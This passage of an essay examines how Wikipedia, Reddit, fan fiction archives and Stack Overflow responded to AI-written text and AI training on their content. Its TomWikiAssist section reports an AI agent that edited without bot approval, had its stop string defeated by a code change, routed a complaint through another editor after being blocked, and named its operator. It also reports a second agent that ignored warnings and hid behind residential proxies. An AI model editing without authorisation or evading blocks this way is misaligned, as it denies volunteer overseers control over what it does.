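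Opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority. The ban got 65.8% and would have reached two-thirds if three opponents had switched sides. Opponents also said nobody could enforce it. The new policy partly concedes this by telling administrators not to block anyone in cases of doubt. A careful user of AI can therefore break the German rule with little risk. The same is true on English Wikipedia, where the guideline acknowledges that some people just write like a language model.

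### Removing text without checking it

A ban on new AI-written text does not deal with the text already there. If someone has pasted machine-written paragraphs into 200 articles, other editors may need months to check each one against its sources. English Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in place by June 2026, now lets them undo such a person's edits without reviewing each one.

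The guideline allows removal of a person's edits only if administrators have blocked the person for using AI, the person has stopped editing, the person has admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup, or editors have agreed at a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. Someone who is blocked must have had time to appeal. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that a model very likely wrote. Whole articles go through a slower process, in which an editor nominates the article and, if nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks the conditions and deletes it.

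Anyone can restore removed text, but they must first check it and its sources and take responsibility for both. The checking is now done by whoever wants the text in the encyclopedia. The method is crude and will remove some accurate sentences along with the bad ones. It is still fairer than it sounds, because editors must establish a pattern before they remove anything and must link to the discussion that established it.

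Software also catches some AI-written text. Since December 2025, a Wikipedia filter has logged edits that look machine-written. In autumn 2026, the site's editing tool began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. In 2023, Stack Exchange promised its moderators a similar warning.

### The agent that edited without permission

Most of these rules are written on the assumption that a person pastes in the text. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then replied that it was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. It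 ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop responding. The program stopped, and a second editor blocked the account. Some days later, the second editor asked on the account's discussion page what the program had been for. Blocked users can normally still edit that page, and the program answered at length and named a person as its operator.

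Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The editor whom the program later complained about searched public records of its code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. The program then posted a complaint about the human editors. It cited Wikipedia's civility rule, because one of them had written "clanker", an insulting word for a robot, and the rule on harassment, because of the string. The block prevented it from filing the complaint in the proper place, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file it. It then lost access to its discussion page as well.

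The block came two weeks before the March guideline, though people often cite it as an example of the ban on AI-written text. Gizmodo reports that the block was for unapproved bot scripts. Every bot on Wikipedia needs approval, and a post on the program's own blog confirmed that nobody had applied for it.

The approval rule would have applied even if every edit had been perfect. It exists so that someone can stop a malfunctioning bot and its operator can repair the damage. TomWikiAssist's user page said "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add", but a program cannot take responsibility in the sense that matters to editors. A human editor who loses an account loses years of standing, and many change their behaviour after a warning to avoid that. When the program named an operator, editors could not tell whether the name was right. Wikipedia also strictly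 forbids revealing an editor's identity, and it was unclear whom to hold responsible for the disclosure.

Editors had been discussing agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some thought the old rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Others pointed out that older bots could be spotted because they edited very fast or in bulk, while an agent can edit at a human pace. A few suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke. One editor replied that this made no difference to how they should proceed, and that anyone in the thread could probably build an agent that would edit undetected.

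On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make a program's traffic look like it comes from a home. Administrators blocked it too. Both accounts were fairly easy to catch, so we can infer little from them about how many others are editing unnoticed. Lebleu was more worried about scale. He told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a human editor could, even with a language model's help.

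TomWikiAssist's creator was surprised by the reaction. In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), the creator said people seemed "really quite disoriented and terrified by it".

### Rules on Reddit

A subreddit's moderators can adopt a rule without asking anyone, so Reddit communities could act much faster than Wikipedia. In 2023 Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, a study of AI-generated posts. The moderators objected that such posts were often inaccurate or of poor quality. They also thought the posts took away the social value of a place where people come to talk to each other, and gave moderators more unpaid work. They had no dependable detectors, so they relied on their own judgement, which was slow and fallible, and tried to persuade members to support the rules so that fewer would break them.

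These interviews cover ChatGPT's first year and a small group of moderators who had thought about the problem. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the written rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits for *AI Rules?*. Few had rules about AI, but the number that did more than doubled in a year. Such rules were more common in large subreddits and in those about art or celebrities. Many of the rules concerned images, so the count overstates how many communities had banned AI-written text.

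Subreddits for social support were less likely than others to have an AI rule, which is surprising if people make these rules to protect human company. Moderators there might not have seen AI-written posts yet, or might have thought such posts were so obviously unwelcome that they didn't need a rule. We can't tell which from a count of written rules.

### What the reasons support

Wikipedia's guideline restricts AI-written text on grounds of reliability, because such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". One of these policies, verifiability, requires that readers can check a statement against a published source. Another forbids original research, meaning conclusions that aren't found in any published source. A model can violate both by writing one plausible sentence with a citation that doesn't support it.

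This reason depends on how good the models are, and it does not count against every use of them. Bjork-James describes an experiment in which the editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, look for errors in each day's featured article, one of those that Wikipedia's editors rate highest. Over a month it flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 that human editors had missed. So a model can make the encyclopedia more accurate when a person checks what it finds. The March guideline restricts writing articles with a model but doesn't prohibit using one to find errors.

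The time reviewers spend checking AI-written text is a better argument for a ban. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to "clean up after them". People broke that contract before 2022 too, but they had to write the text themselves. Now somebody can generate an article in a minute, and a reviewer may need hours to find out whether its references exist and support its claims.

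Suppose checking a new article takes two hours and writing a good one takes ten. If half of the machine-written articles pass, reviewers spend four hours for each one they can keep, less than half the time it takes to write one. If one in ten passes, they spend twenty hours, enough to write two articles themselves. If fewer than one in five pass, volunteers do better to refuse machine-written articles altogether, even though they will turn away some good ones. Even at a higher pass rate, more articles may arrive than the limited number of reviewers can check. English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low.

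Better models would raise the share of AI-written articles that pass review. They would not shorten the checking much, because a reviewer can't tell which articles are sound without checking them. If anything, fewer and subtler mistakes are harder to find. A community could reasonably lift a ban once it had evidence that nearly all AI-written articles were sound, and then check only a sample.

Editors also want a human who can answer for each edit. This is a strong reason to keep out unapproved agents like TomWikiAssist, but a weaker one for banning AI-written text in general, since a person who pastes in a paragraph has an account that administrators can warn or block. Still, that person may be unable to answer other editors' questions without asking the chatbot, whereas someone who wrote the text from a book can say which page a sentence came from and why they left out the next one.

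Finally, many people simply want to write, read and argue with other people. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair. German supporters of the ban proposed "By humans, for humans" as a seal of quality. This reason would still apply if AI models never made mistakes. It is most persuasive for discussion pages and for much of Reddit. An editor trying to reach a compromise needs to know what the other person would accept, and a generated reply may not reveal it. The reason is less persuasive for encyclopedia articles, since someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol isn't looking for human contact.

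### The case for judging the text

Opponents of the German ban argued that editors should judge text by its quality, not by how it was produced. An encyclopedia exists to inform its readers, and a true, well-sourced paragraph informs them equally well whoever or whatever wrote it. The older rules already allow editors to remove false paragraphs, so on this view a ban adds only the removal of good text. It also falls hardest on people who are open about using AI, because those who hide it and tidy up the result will mostly go undetected. Knipel and another veteran editor, Andrew Lih, worried in 2023 that Wikipedia was developing a "knee-jerk resistance to change".

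Opponents of this view can point out that Wikipedia has long included automated text. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned American census data into short encyclopedia entries, and it started the vast majority of Wikipedia's articles on American towns, cities and counties. But rambot filled in sentences from a table, so an editor who had checked a few towns could trust the method for the rest. A few checks aren't enough for a language model, which can get 20 towns right and invent a mayor for the next one.

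In its blog posts, TomWikiAssist defended its edits on their merits. One post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, protested that "the edits cited verifiable sources". Another, *Being Flagged* (tom, 2026), said that disclosure lets people check the work "knowing what generated it", and that this is separate from whether the edits are correct. The distinction is sensible, but it counts against the complaint, because reviewers who know that a model wrote an article know that they have to check every reference, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

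The argument from merit is strongest when a conscientious editor drafts a paragraph with a model, reads every source, corrects the draft and takes responsibility for it. Concerns about reliability and accountability give little reason to refuse that paragraph, and the editor has already done most of the checking. The March guideline still forbids it. Its defenders can say that an exception for carefully checked text would be useless, because careless editors also believe they have been careful, and reviewers would have to repeat the checks to find out who was right. This is a good reason for a simple rule, but defenders who give it accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong about a particular paragraph.

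A community can be entitled to ban AI-written text even if the ban isn't the best possible rule. Wikipedia's editors do the checking, so the ban is mainly a decision about how they spend their own time. It doesn't silence anyone, because people who want a machine-written encyclopedia can make one. Elon Musk's company xAI did so with Grokipedia, which launched with roughly 800,000 machine-generated articles. The editors are entitled to decide what the encyclopedia accepts, but they can still be wrong about who used a model, and an editor they wrongly accuse has a valid complaint however the majority votes.

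## The view that authors must be asked before AI uses their work

Wikipedia's ban keeps machine-written text out of its articles but doesn't stop AI companies from copying them. Fan fiction writers were among the first to object to such copying, according to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*. Many of them believe that developers should ask the author before training a model on a story.

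### What fan writers expect of each other

Fan writers give their stories away, but they expect other people not to charge money for fan fiction or take someone else's. Betsy Rosenblatt, a law professor who chaired the legal committee of the Organization for Transformative Works, described these expectations to the journalist Rose Eveleth as "no one should get paid for this, but everyone should know what's mine" (*The Fanfic Sex Trope That Caught a Plundering AI Red-Handed*, 2023). Writers habitually link to the people who influenced or helped them.

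Archive of Our Own enforces the first rule. Its authors may not advertise paid writing or link to a tip jar, partly because a story about someone else's characters is easier to defend in court if nobody profits from it. Rebecca Tushnet, a founder of the charity that runs the archive, said in Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* that fans had needed "a non-commercial space" of their own. In Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture*, a writer who had published about 750,000 words of fan fiction over 15 years described these stories as gifts "from an individual to the collective", given without expecting anything back.

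A fan writer's complaint about AI differs from a novelist's. A novelist may lose sales to AI, but a fan writer was never going to earn anything. Rosenblatt said many fan writers are offended that someone else makes money from work they deliberately kept out of the market. Payment from an AI company wouldn't obviously resolve that complaint.

### How writers found out

Common Crawl is a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the collection to anyone who wants it. Many language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, learned partly from this collection, which contained stories from Archive of Our Own. When the archive's volunteers realised this, they added code in December 2022 asking Common Crawl not to copy the site. This could not undo earlier copying, as the OTW, the charity that runs the archive, explained in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. The volunteers also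 limited how fast one visitor can load pages. But search engines, academic researchers and the Wayback Machine, a public library of old web pages, use the same copying techniques, so blocking every copying program would have shut them out too.

Many writers learned of the copying from an experiment with Sudowrite, a paid writing assistant built on GPT-3 that suggests what might come after a sentence the user types. A fan writer called kafetheresu gave it phrases from the Omegaverse, a set of conventions that started among fans of the television series *Supernatural*. Omegaverse stories, most of them erotic, divide people into alphas, betas and omegas, who recognise each other by scent and usually mate for life. Sudowrite continued kafetheresu's phrases using the same conventions.

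Eveleth repeated the experiment and concluded that the program could only have learned this from fan fiction sites, but the evidence is more mixed. Kafetheresu's opening sentence already mentioned "Alphas and Omegas", so it's not very surprising that the continuation made the hero an omega. Eveleth's opening mentioned a scent and "one particular Alpha", and the continuation raised the possibility that the alpha had "found his mate", which the prompt had not suggested. That is better evidence that the program had learned the genre's conventions, though it might have learned some of them from published novels or from fans' explanations of the Omegaverse. But the archive confirmed that Common Crawl had copied its stories, which makes Eveleth's conclusion likely.

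Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the stories it used. The archive held about 32 billion words in 2019, and the Gizmodo essay assumes that most or all of them went into GPT. The 32 billion figure is closer to an upper limit, because Common Crawl doesn't copy every page of a site and GPT-3's training covered only part of OpenAI's web collection.

James Yu, Sudowrite's chief technology officer, had never heard of the Omegaverse before the experiment. He told Eveleth he would like writers to be able to opt in and get paid, but OpenAI offered no way to do this. He also said models would become noticeably worse if people could opt out in large numbers. Critics answered that a system is morally flawed if it works only by using people's writing against their wishes.

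Some writers responded by hiding their stories from the public. UBC Allard Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a writing marathon called "Knot in My Name", in which others tried to corrupt the models by flooding the web with Omegaverse stories. Training on these stories would most likely just make the models more accurate about the Omegaverse.

### The April 2025 dataset

In early April 2025 a user called nyuuzyou posted a copy of most of the archive on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and training data. Every work on the archive has a number in its web address. According to *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, nyuuzyou went through the numbers from 1 to 63.2 million and kept every public work, about 12.6 million in all. The archive held a little over 15 million works later that year, so the copy contained roughly four-fifths of it. Each entry had the full text, the title, the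 author's username, the date and the labels that authors attach to their stories, such as characters, relationships and content warnings. In the announcement, nyuuzyou called it "the most expensive dataset I've created so far".

The fullest account of what happened next is *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on Fanlore, a fan history wiki that belongs to the same charity as the archive. The title shows that its contributors opposed the dataset, but the article also reports its defenders' arguments.

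PaperDemon, a site for art and writing, broke the news on 15 April. It was one of seven sites that nyuuzyou had copied, and the copy included 49,382 of its artworks and 2,950 pieces of writing. Members of the subreddit r/AO3 also found the archive's stories on Hugging Face, and hundreds posted furious reactions. A Tumblr user built a search engine so that authors could look up their usernames.

The sites and their users sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under this American law, a copyright owner can tell a web host that a file infringes, and the host protects itself from liability by removing it promptly. The uploader can object, and the host may then restore the file unless the owner goes to court. By 23 April Hugging Face had disabled the archive's dataset, and the others were disabled or gone. Nyuuzyou objected formally but had received no reply a week later.

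Nyuuzyou also put the data on ModelScope, a Chinese site, and on a personal website in Russia. ModelScope's copy disappeared within hours, but the one in Russia stayed up. Some fans proposed reporting it to the Russian and Chinese authorities for containing gay and pornographic stories, though this would have meant asking censors to act against the kind of writing the archive exists to protect.

One defender of the dataset, hikitoxin, said the charity had no right to send a takedown notice because it doesn't own the stories. This is a serious legal point, since a notice must come from the copyright owner, here the author, or someone the owner has authorised. Hikitoxin accepted that individual authors could send notices, but maintained that the dataset was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A notice also has to include contact details and a signature,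 and many fan writers use pseudonyms because they don't want employers or relatives to find their stories. If each of them had to complain separately, many would have to choose between protecting their privacy and enforcing their rights.

Another defender, Kalomaze, compared the protest to opposing the drug industry by taking a flamethrower to a local clinic. Kalomaze argued that the big AI companies had quietly copied the same sort of material, so the protest would only hurt small developers who shared their data openly. The writers could indeed act against nyuuzyou only because nyuuzyou had been open. But publishing the data also harmed the writers in another way, because anyone could now download their stories with their usernames attached, including stories they might later delete from the archive.

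### Restricting works

The archive lets authors restrict a story to logged-in users. Nyuuzyou's dataset contained only unrestricted works, and after its discovery many writers restricted theirs and urged others to do the same. After the earlier Sudowrite experiment, one writer had said, "I never liked the idea of hiding my work," but then restricted it.

The inconvenience to readers is fairly small. They need an account, which is free but requires an invitation that can take an hour or more to arrive. The archive passed 11 million registered users in June 2026, according to OTW's *AO3 News* (2026). Restriction gives limited protection, because it does not affect copies already made, and a logged-in reader can still download a story and pass it on.

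This became obvious after the archive went offline on 29 October 2026 following a security incident. Its volunteers expected repairs to take two to four weeks. Minkel (2026) recounts in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* that readers began sharing large collections of downloaded stories, and within two days people were putting up substitute archives.

One of these, ao3.life, offered stories to read and sold audiobooks with an AI-generated voice. Its creator, who used the name Ganesh, had set AI agents to search the internet for "all drives, scrapes, and sources", so the stories could have come from any old copy still online. Cole (2026), in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*, reports that the site had 126,592 users and received more than 2,000 takedown requests in the single day it was up. Ganesh closed it on 2 November with an apology. One author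 found all their stories there despite having restricted every one. Others had left theirs open and could not restrict them while the archive was down. The site asked authors to prove who they were by leaving a note on their archive profile, which they could not reach either.

Ganesh had offered authors 91% of the profits and promised to hold the money until they collected it. This did not satisfy them, though there was little to share because only about 11 audiobooks were sold. They mostly wanted their stories removed, whereas someone who objected mainly to losing income might have haggled over the percentage.

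By the time the archive came back on 15 November, some writers were saying they would delete their work altogether. They were angry at readers as well as programmers, because readers had also shared the stories without asking. Minkel traces the quarrel to a longer-term change, in which huge numbers of people have started reading fan fiction without joining the communities that write it. Those readers may never have learned the rules writers thought everyone knew.

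### The deleted answers on Stack Overflow

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that OpenAI would pay for continuous access to the site's questions and answers and could use them to train models. Some contributors deleted their answers in protest. Others replaced them with gibberish, in one case a long row of the letter h, or changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI.

Most of the changes to answers did not last. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, found a spike in moderators restoring earlier versions of posts. These moderators were volunteers undoing other volunteers' protest, and many of them had been on strike against the company less than a year before. The site also suspended users for deleting answers, according to a report quoted in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

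Scholtz and colleagues followed the site's policy discussions from April 2023 to July 2025. They collected 328 posts responding to four company announcements about AI and closely read 81 of them, all by people with more than 1,000 reputation points. The announcement of the OpenAI deal had the worst reception, with 1,065 more votes against it than for it. The researchers sorted the complaints into five groups:

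- Attribution: contributors received no visible credit when a model used their answers. One asked what they would get for curating a data set for a multi-billion dollar corporation, and the comment scored 314.
- Compensation: the company was selling work that others had done for nothing.
- Autonomy: nobody had asked contributors or given them a way to opt out. A comment whose author felt "violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited" scored 460.
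- Trust: people thought phrases such as "socially responsible AI" were empty.
- Representation: contributors felt shut out of decisions, and some accused the company of wording its 2025 survey to produce answers favourable to AI.

These are the opinions of experienced users who cared enough to answer an announcement they mostly disliked. About 9% of active users had enough reputation to be included, and the researchers don't claim the results describe the whole site. The study is good evidence of what the objections were, but much weaker evidence of how many people shared them.

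It also only partly supports the view that authors must be asked. Reactions were 99% negative on compensation and 98% on attribution, compared with 84% on autonomy. One commenter's wish for a "veto vote" on the company's partnership with Google scored 4, while another's wish to be paid scored 104. Scores depend a lot on how early a comment appears and who sees it, but some of these contributors would probably have accepted the deal if it had included credit or a share of the money. Fan writers seem less willing to accept such terms.

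A chatbot that looks up an answer on Stack Overflow can link to it, and the company promised that answers shown in ChatGPT would be "attributed". Attribution is technically hard when answers are used for training, because every text changes the same internal numbers and developers usually can't tell which of a million answers produced a particular line of code. If volunteers contributed their answers on the condition that they be credited, a company that trains on those answers has no practical way to meet that condition.

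### A gift on known terms

The fan writers argue that giving something to a community on terms its members understand is not the same as giving it to whoever comes along later. Suppose a choir lets the neighbours sit in on its rehearsals, and one of them records a rehearsal and sells the recording to an advertiser. The singers have lost no money and can still sing, but the neighbour has wronged them because the invitation to listen didn't include permission to sell a recording.

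This explains why writers can object to copying that leaves the original in place, and why many dislike opt-out schemes, which the archive's legal committee has supported. A commenter under the archive's 2023 statement pointed out that opting out leaves all the work to the writers, many of whom don't know that anyone has copied their work, and some of whom have died. If the gift never covered AI training, the developer has to ask and can't treat silence as consent.

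Fan writers themselves usually take characters and settings from novelists and film studios without permission, and one user of the archive argued that AI developers were doing much the same thing. *AO3 vs AI* also reports that user's warning that stricter copyright could endanger fan fiction. These points are a good reply to anyone who says that a creator must always give permission. Fan writers say openly whose characters they are using and don't sell the result, and their better claim is the narrower one that people who use their stories should do the same. Sudowrite charged its customers and could not have told them whose stories it had learned from.

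The narrower claim still depends on people knowing the terms. On the archive, at least the writers mostly know them, because the rules ban commerce and newcomers soon hear about the rest. But the stories were also open to anyone with a web browser, and writers had long put up with search engines and researchers copying their work. Stack Overflow is a harder case for the argument. Its contributors published under a licence that allows commercial reuse, so they can't say that making money from their answers broke the terms. They can still complain about missing credit, because the licence requires attribution.

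### What deletion does to readers

Deleting an answer also affects people who had no part in the deal. Suppose a hospital technician is trying to fix a ten-year-old program, and the only explanation of the error message was in a 2014 answer that its author has deleted. The technician spends an evening on the problem or gives up. The deletion probably doesn't hurt OpenAI, because many people have copies of the site's old free downloads. Replacing an answer with gibberish is worse for readers than deleting it, because they may waste time trying to work out what happened.

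Deleting old answers was a badly aimed protest against AI training. It was also unfair to other contributors, because an answer with one name on it may contain several people's edits and corrections. Moderators had good reason to restore the posts.

Fan fiction is different because one person usually wrote the whole story, and the archive has always let authors delete their work. In the argument over the 2025 dataset, a writer called RaraeAves argued that the archive would still serve its main purpose, storing writers' work, even if every author locked every story. "Reader experience is nice, but not the core of the site," RaraeAves wrote. Many readers would dispute that, and some had grown to depend on the stories, as the panic during the outage showed. But authors aren't obliged to keep providing stories because readers have enjoyed them for years. The technician has a stronger complaint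 than the fan fiction reader, because Stack Overflow's contributors set out together to build a lasting reference for strangers.

The harm to readers counts against deletion as a tactic, but it doesn't show that the company was entitled to go ahead with the deal without asking contributors. Stack Overflow could have let them keep their answers on the site but exclude those answers from the feed it sold to OpenAI. Scholtz and colleagues recommend this kind of choice and point to Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which people donate voice recordings under clear consent terms and can withdraw. An opt-out would not have stopped anyone from copying the public pages, and OpenAI would have kept whatever it already had. But a contributor who objected to the deal could have opted out without taking an answer away from the technician.

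## The view that freely shared work should stay free for any use

Some contributors think AI developers shouldn't need permission to train on their work. They gave it away so that anyone could use it, and they see a rule against AI training as breaking that promise, even if they dislike the companies doing it. People who hold this view include Wikipedia editors, programmers, librarians and some fan fiction writers, though it is also convenient for AI companies.

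### The case against adding conditions

In *Wait, not like that* (2025), the technology writer Molly White describes a common experience among contributors to free projects. They release their work for anyone to use, then see a use they hate, such as someone selling a Wikipedia article as an e-book on Amazon or a trillion-dollar company training a language model on it. Their first impulse is to tighten the terms. White sympathises, but thinks that doing so would destroy what they set out to build.

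Her main argument is that no licence can rule out every use a contributor might later dislike and still let strangers reuse the work without asking. If people have to ask, only those with time, money and bargaining power will do it. Asking is even harder on Wikipedia, where a long article can have hundreds of authors, and a teacher who wants to adapt one for a class can't write to all of them.

Barriers meant for AI companies also stop other people. A paywall shuts out readers who can't pay, and a puzzle that checks that visitors are human shuts out some disabled people. Stricter terms may not work, since companies already train on books whose authors reserved all their rights. Creative Commons, the charity that writes the licences, warns that a more restrictive licence may prevent a translation the author would have welcomed and still not prevent AI training.

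White asks whether it matters if a child learns to calculate compound interest from Wikipedia itself or from ChatGPT, which learned it from Wikipedia. It's hard to see why it would matter to an editor who wrote the article so that people would understand compound interest, as long as the chatbot gets it right.

She still wants AI companies to pay for the heavy load they put on Wikipedia's servers and to give credit, because when they don't link to Wikipedia, fewer people visit and become editors or donors. She wants contributors to negotiate these agreements collectively, as unions do. This is the weakest part of her case, because a contract binds only a company that signs it, and one that can copy the pages for free has little reason to sign unless it wants a faster or more reliable supply.

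### What the licence says about a trained model

Wikipedia and Stack Exchange use the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (BY-SA) licence. It lets anyone copy and adapt the text "for any purpose, even commercially", as DevClass quoted it during the 2023 strike. People who share the text must credit the author, put any adaptation under the same licence and add no further restrictions. So a publisher can sell a book of Stack Exchange answers, as jlericson (2023), a former Stack Exchange employee, explains in *The data dump diversion*, but can't stop a buyer from copying it and giving the copies away.

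The licence's requirements for someone who trains a model are much less clear. According to Creative Commons, the licence's terms apply only if the copying needs permission under copyright law. A critic who quotes a sentence in a review doesn't need the author's permission, so the author's licence can't impose conditions on the quotation. If the law also allows copying for AI training without permission, contributors' conditions don't apply to that either.

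Even if training needs permission, the duties to give credit and share alike begin only when a developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. Developers can argue that a model is neither, because it contains statistical patterns, which copyright doesn't protect. But models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, and the only way to find out whether a model has memorised a passage is to get it to produce something very close to the original. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also argue that it has shared only the model's answers.

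If the conditions did apply, ShareAlike would be more demanding than attribution. On the most cautious reading, a developer who published a model trained on Wikipedia would have to release it under BY-SA. Creative Commons thinks a link to the training dataset could satisfy the attribution condition, though the link would not identify who wrote a particular answer.

American courts have not settled whether AI training needs permission. Developers rely on a fair use defence, which judges decide case by case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that defence for training on books, but both rulings depended on the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). One judge considered Anthropic's training separately from its library of pirated copies.

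Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time and rejected the fair use defence. The start-up Ross Intelligence had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law to train a competing legal search engine. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Whether it applies to them was still an open question in early November, when Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

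European Union law is closer to the free-use view. It allows developers to copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form, as Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) explains. Opting out could even help keep models open, because contributors could reserve their rights and then permit training only if developers share the resulting models under the same terms. They would need a new licence to do this.

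### Creative Commons has second thoughts

Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, said in 2023 that Creative Commons should address AI in an updated licence. That year Creative Commons still said that AI training would be fair use in most cases. It has since become more sympathetic to contributors who object, but has decided not to change the licences.

Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) states that the organisation's licences deliberately cover only copyright and that people rely on their standard terms. It also describes a split in the open movement, where some members regard any tool that tries to control AI beyond copyright as "a betrayal" and others regard it as "an imperative". Creative Commons had planned a set of labels that authors could use to tell AI developers their preferences, but people it consulted objected that labels without enforcement would not shift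 power. It is now working on a broader set of tools, and its *CC Signals* page gives early 2027 as the planned date for a test version of the first legal tool.

A lawyer who spent years campaigning for open licensing goes further in Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026), admitting that the movement had been "undervaluing the role of boundaries around reuse". This is a considerable concession from the organisation that did most to popularise free reuse. But it doesn't answer White's practical objection, because boundaries may still keep out teachers even if AI companies can ignore them.

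### The Archive of Our Own dispute

In May 2023 the charity that runs Archive of Our Own published part of an interview with Betsy Rosenblatt, the chair of its legal committee. She said she was excited that "AIs are reading fan fiction now", according to Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?*. Writers who had learned months earlier that AI developers had copied their stories were furious, and some called on her to resign.

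One defender explained Rosenblatt's reasoning in a comment under the statement that OTW published afterwards. Rosenblatt had compared models trained on fan fiction with models trained only on works from before 1927, whose American copyright had expired, and the former would learn more contemporary and diverse ideas. A critic replied that models had already been trained on so much text that more fan fiction would hardly change their biases, which developers mostly had to correct by hand. Another participant pointed out that calling something fair use is a legal opinion, not a moral endorsement. Many writers still thought that Rosenblatt, as their own lawyer, should have asked them before celebrating.

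The charity deleted the excerpt and apologised. It promised to keep trying to block mass copying, though its efforts did not prevent the 2025 scrape. It also said the archive would continue to accept stories written partly or wholly with AI. This made many people angrier, and some writers threatened to remove their stories. One Twitter user said they would rather the archive received "one hundred thousand unreadably bad human-written fics" a day than a single AI one.

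Some commenters thought it contradictory for the archive to oppose scraping but host stories that depended on it. But the archive's purpose is to preserve all fan works, including bad ones. Fans founded it partly because operators of commercial sites had deleted stories they found distasteful, so its volunteers have good reason to be wary of deciding which stories deserve to be included.

A person who uses AI to write a story may be a fan, even though, as one writer objected, "A computer is not a fan." Fanlore's *AI Generated Content* describes an April Fool's story about two characters from the series *Attack on Titan*. The story's author spliced together three ChatGPT attempts and had to correct the program because it made the wrong man the tea expert, so it would be odd to say that no fan was involved.

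Fan fiction also depends on fair use, so if its writers persuaded courts to narrow the doctrine to stop AI training, film studios might use the same rulings against them. That danger is limited because fan fiction is non-commercial and transforms its sources, as UBC Allard Law notes. A court could therefore rule against a company that sells substitutes for the originals and leave unpaid fan writers alone. One commenter feared instead that hosting AI-written stories would weaken the archive's own claim to fair use.

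According to *Celebrating 50+ Years of Fair Use*, Rosenblatt later took part in a briefing for Congress where speakers argued that community norms handle credit better than copyright does, and gave fan writers as an example. Norms work well among fan writers, who risk their reputation if they copy someone without saying so, but OpenAI has no such reputation to lose among them.

### Could the archive enforce a ban?

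The archive's defenders also said that nobody could enforce a ban without harming human authors. Detectors make mistakes, and moderators who judged by behaviour would too, because a writer who moves ten years of stories from an old website in one afternoon can look like a spammer using a chatbot. In 2023 a program left comments on thousands of the archive's stories, claiming that a detector had identified them as AI-written. Under a ban, volunteers might have had to investigate each of those accusations.

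A petition quoted under OTW's statement tried to avoid this by asking for a ban with no detectors and no special tool for reporting suspected stories. The archive would state in its terms that it didn't allow AI-written work, and might ask authors to tick a box confirming that a human wrote the story. One supporter argued that such a ban, like a law against littering, is worth having even if it isn't harshly enforced.

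This largely answers the worry about false accusations. But people who use AI would then have a reason to hide it. At present they can label their stories, and readers can filter them out. The choice is therefore between a rule that reflects what most of the protesting writers believe and a label that helps readers avoid AI-written stories. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, has made such labels compulsory and lets users hide labelled works.

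SquidgeWorld, another fan archive, banned AI-generated works after the controversy. Fanlore reports that it announced they were "not supported, wanted, or allowed in the archive", except for fragments in essays about fandom. SquidgeWorld can't detect AI any better than anyone else, so its rule must rely mostly on honesty. But authors it turns away can post on Archive of Our Own, and writers who want to avoid AI-written stories can use SquidgeWorld. Fans are better off with both archives than they would be if either imposed its rule on everyone.

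### The Stack Exchange data dump

Stack Exchange contributors have protested against AI companies copying their work, but they have also protested against Stack Exchange itself for making the work harder to copy. The company used to upload a copy of the network's public posts every quarter to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Wu and colleagues describe projects that relied on this "data dump" to make offline versions for prisoners and people in places such as Antarctica. The dump was also a safeguard, because the founders had promised to keep a copy with an outside organisation so that the answers would stay open.

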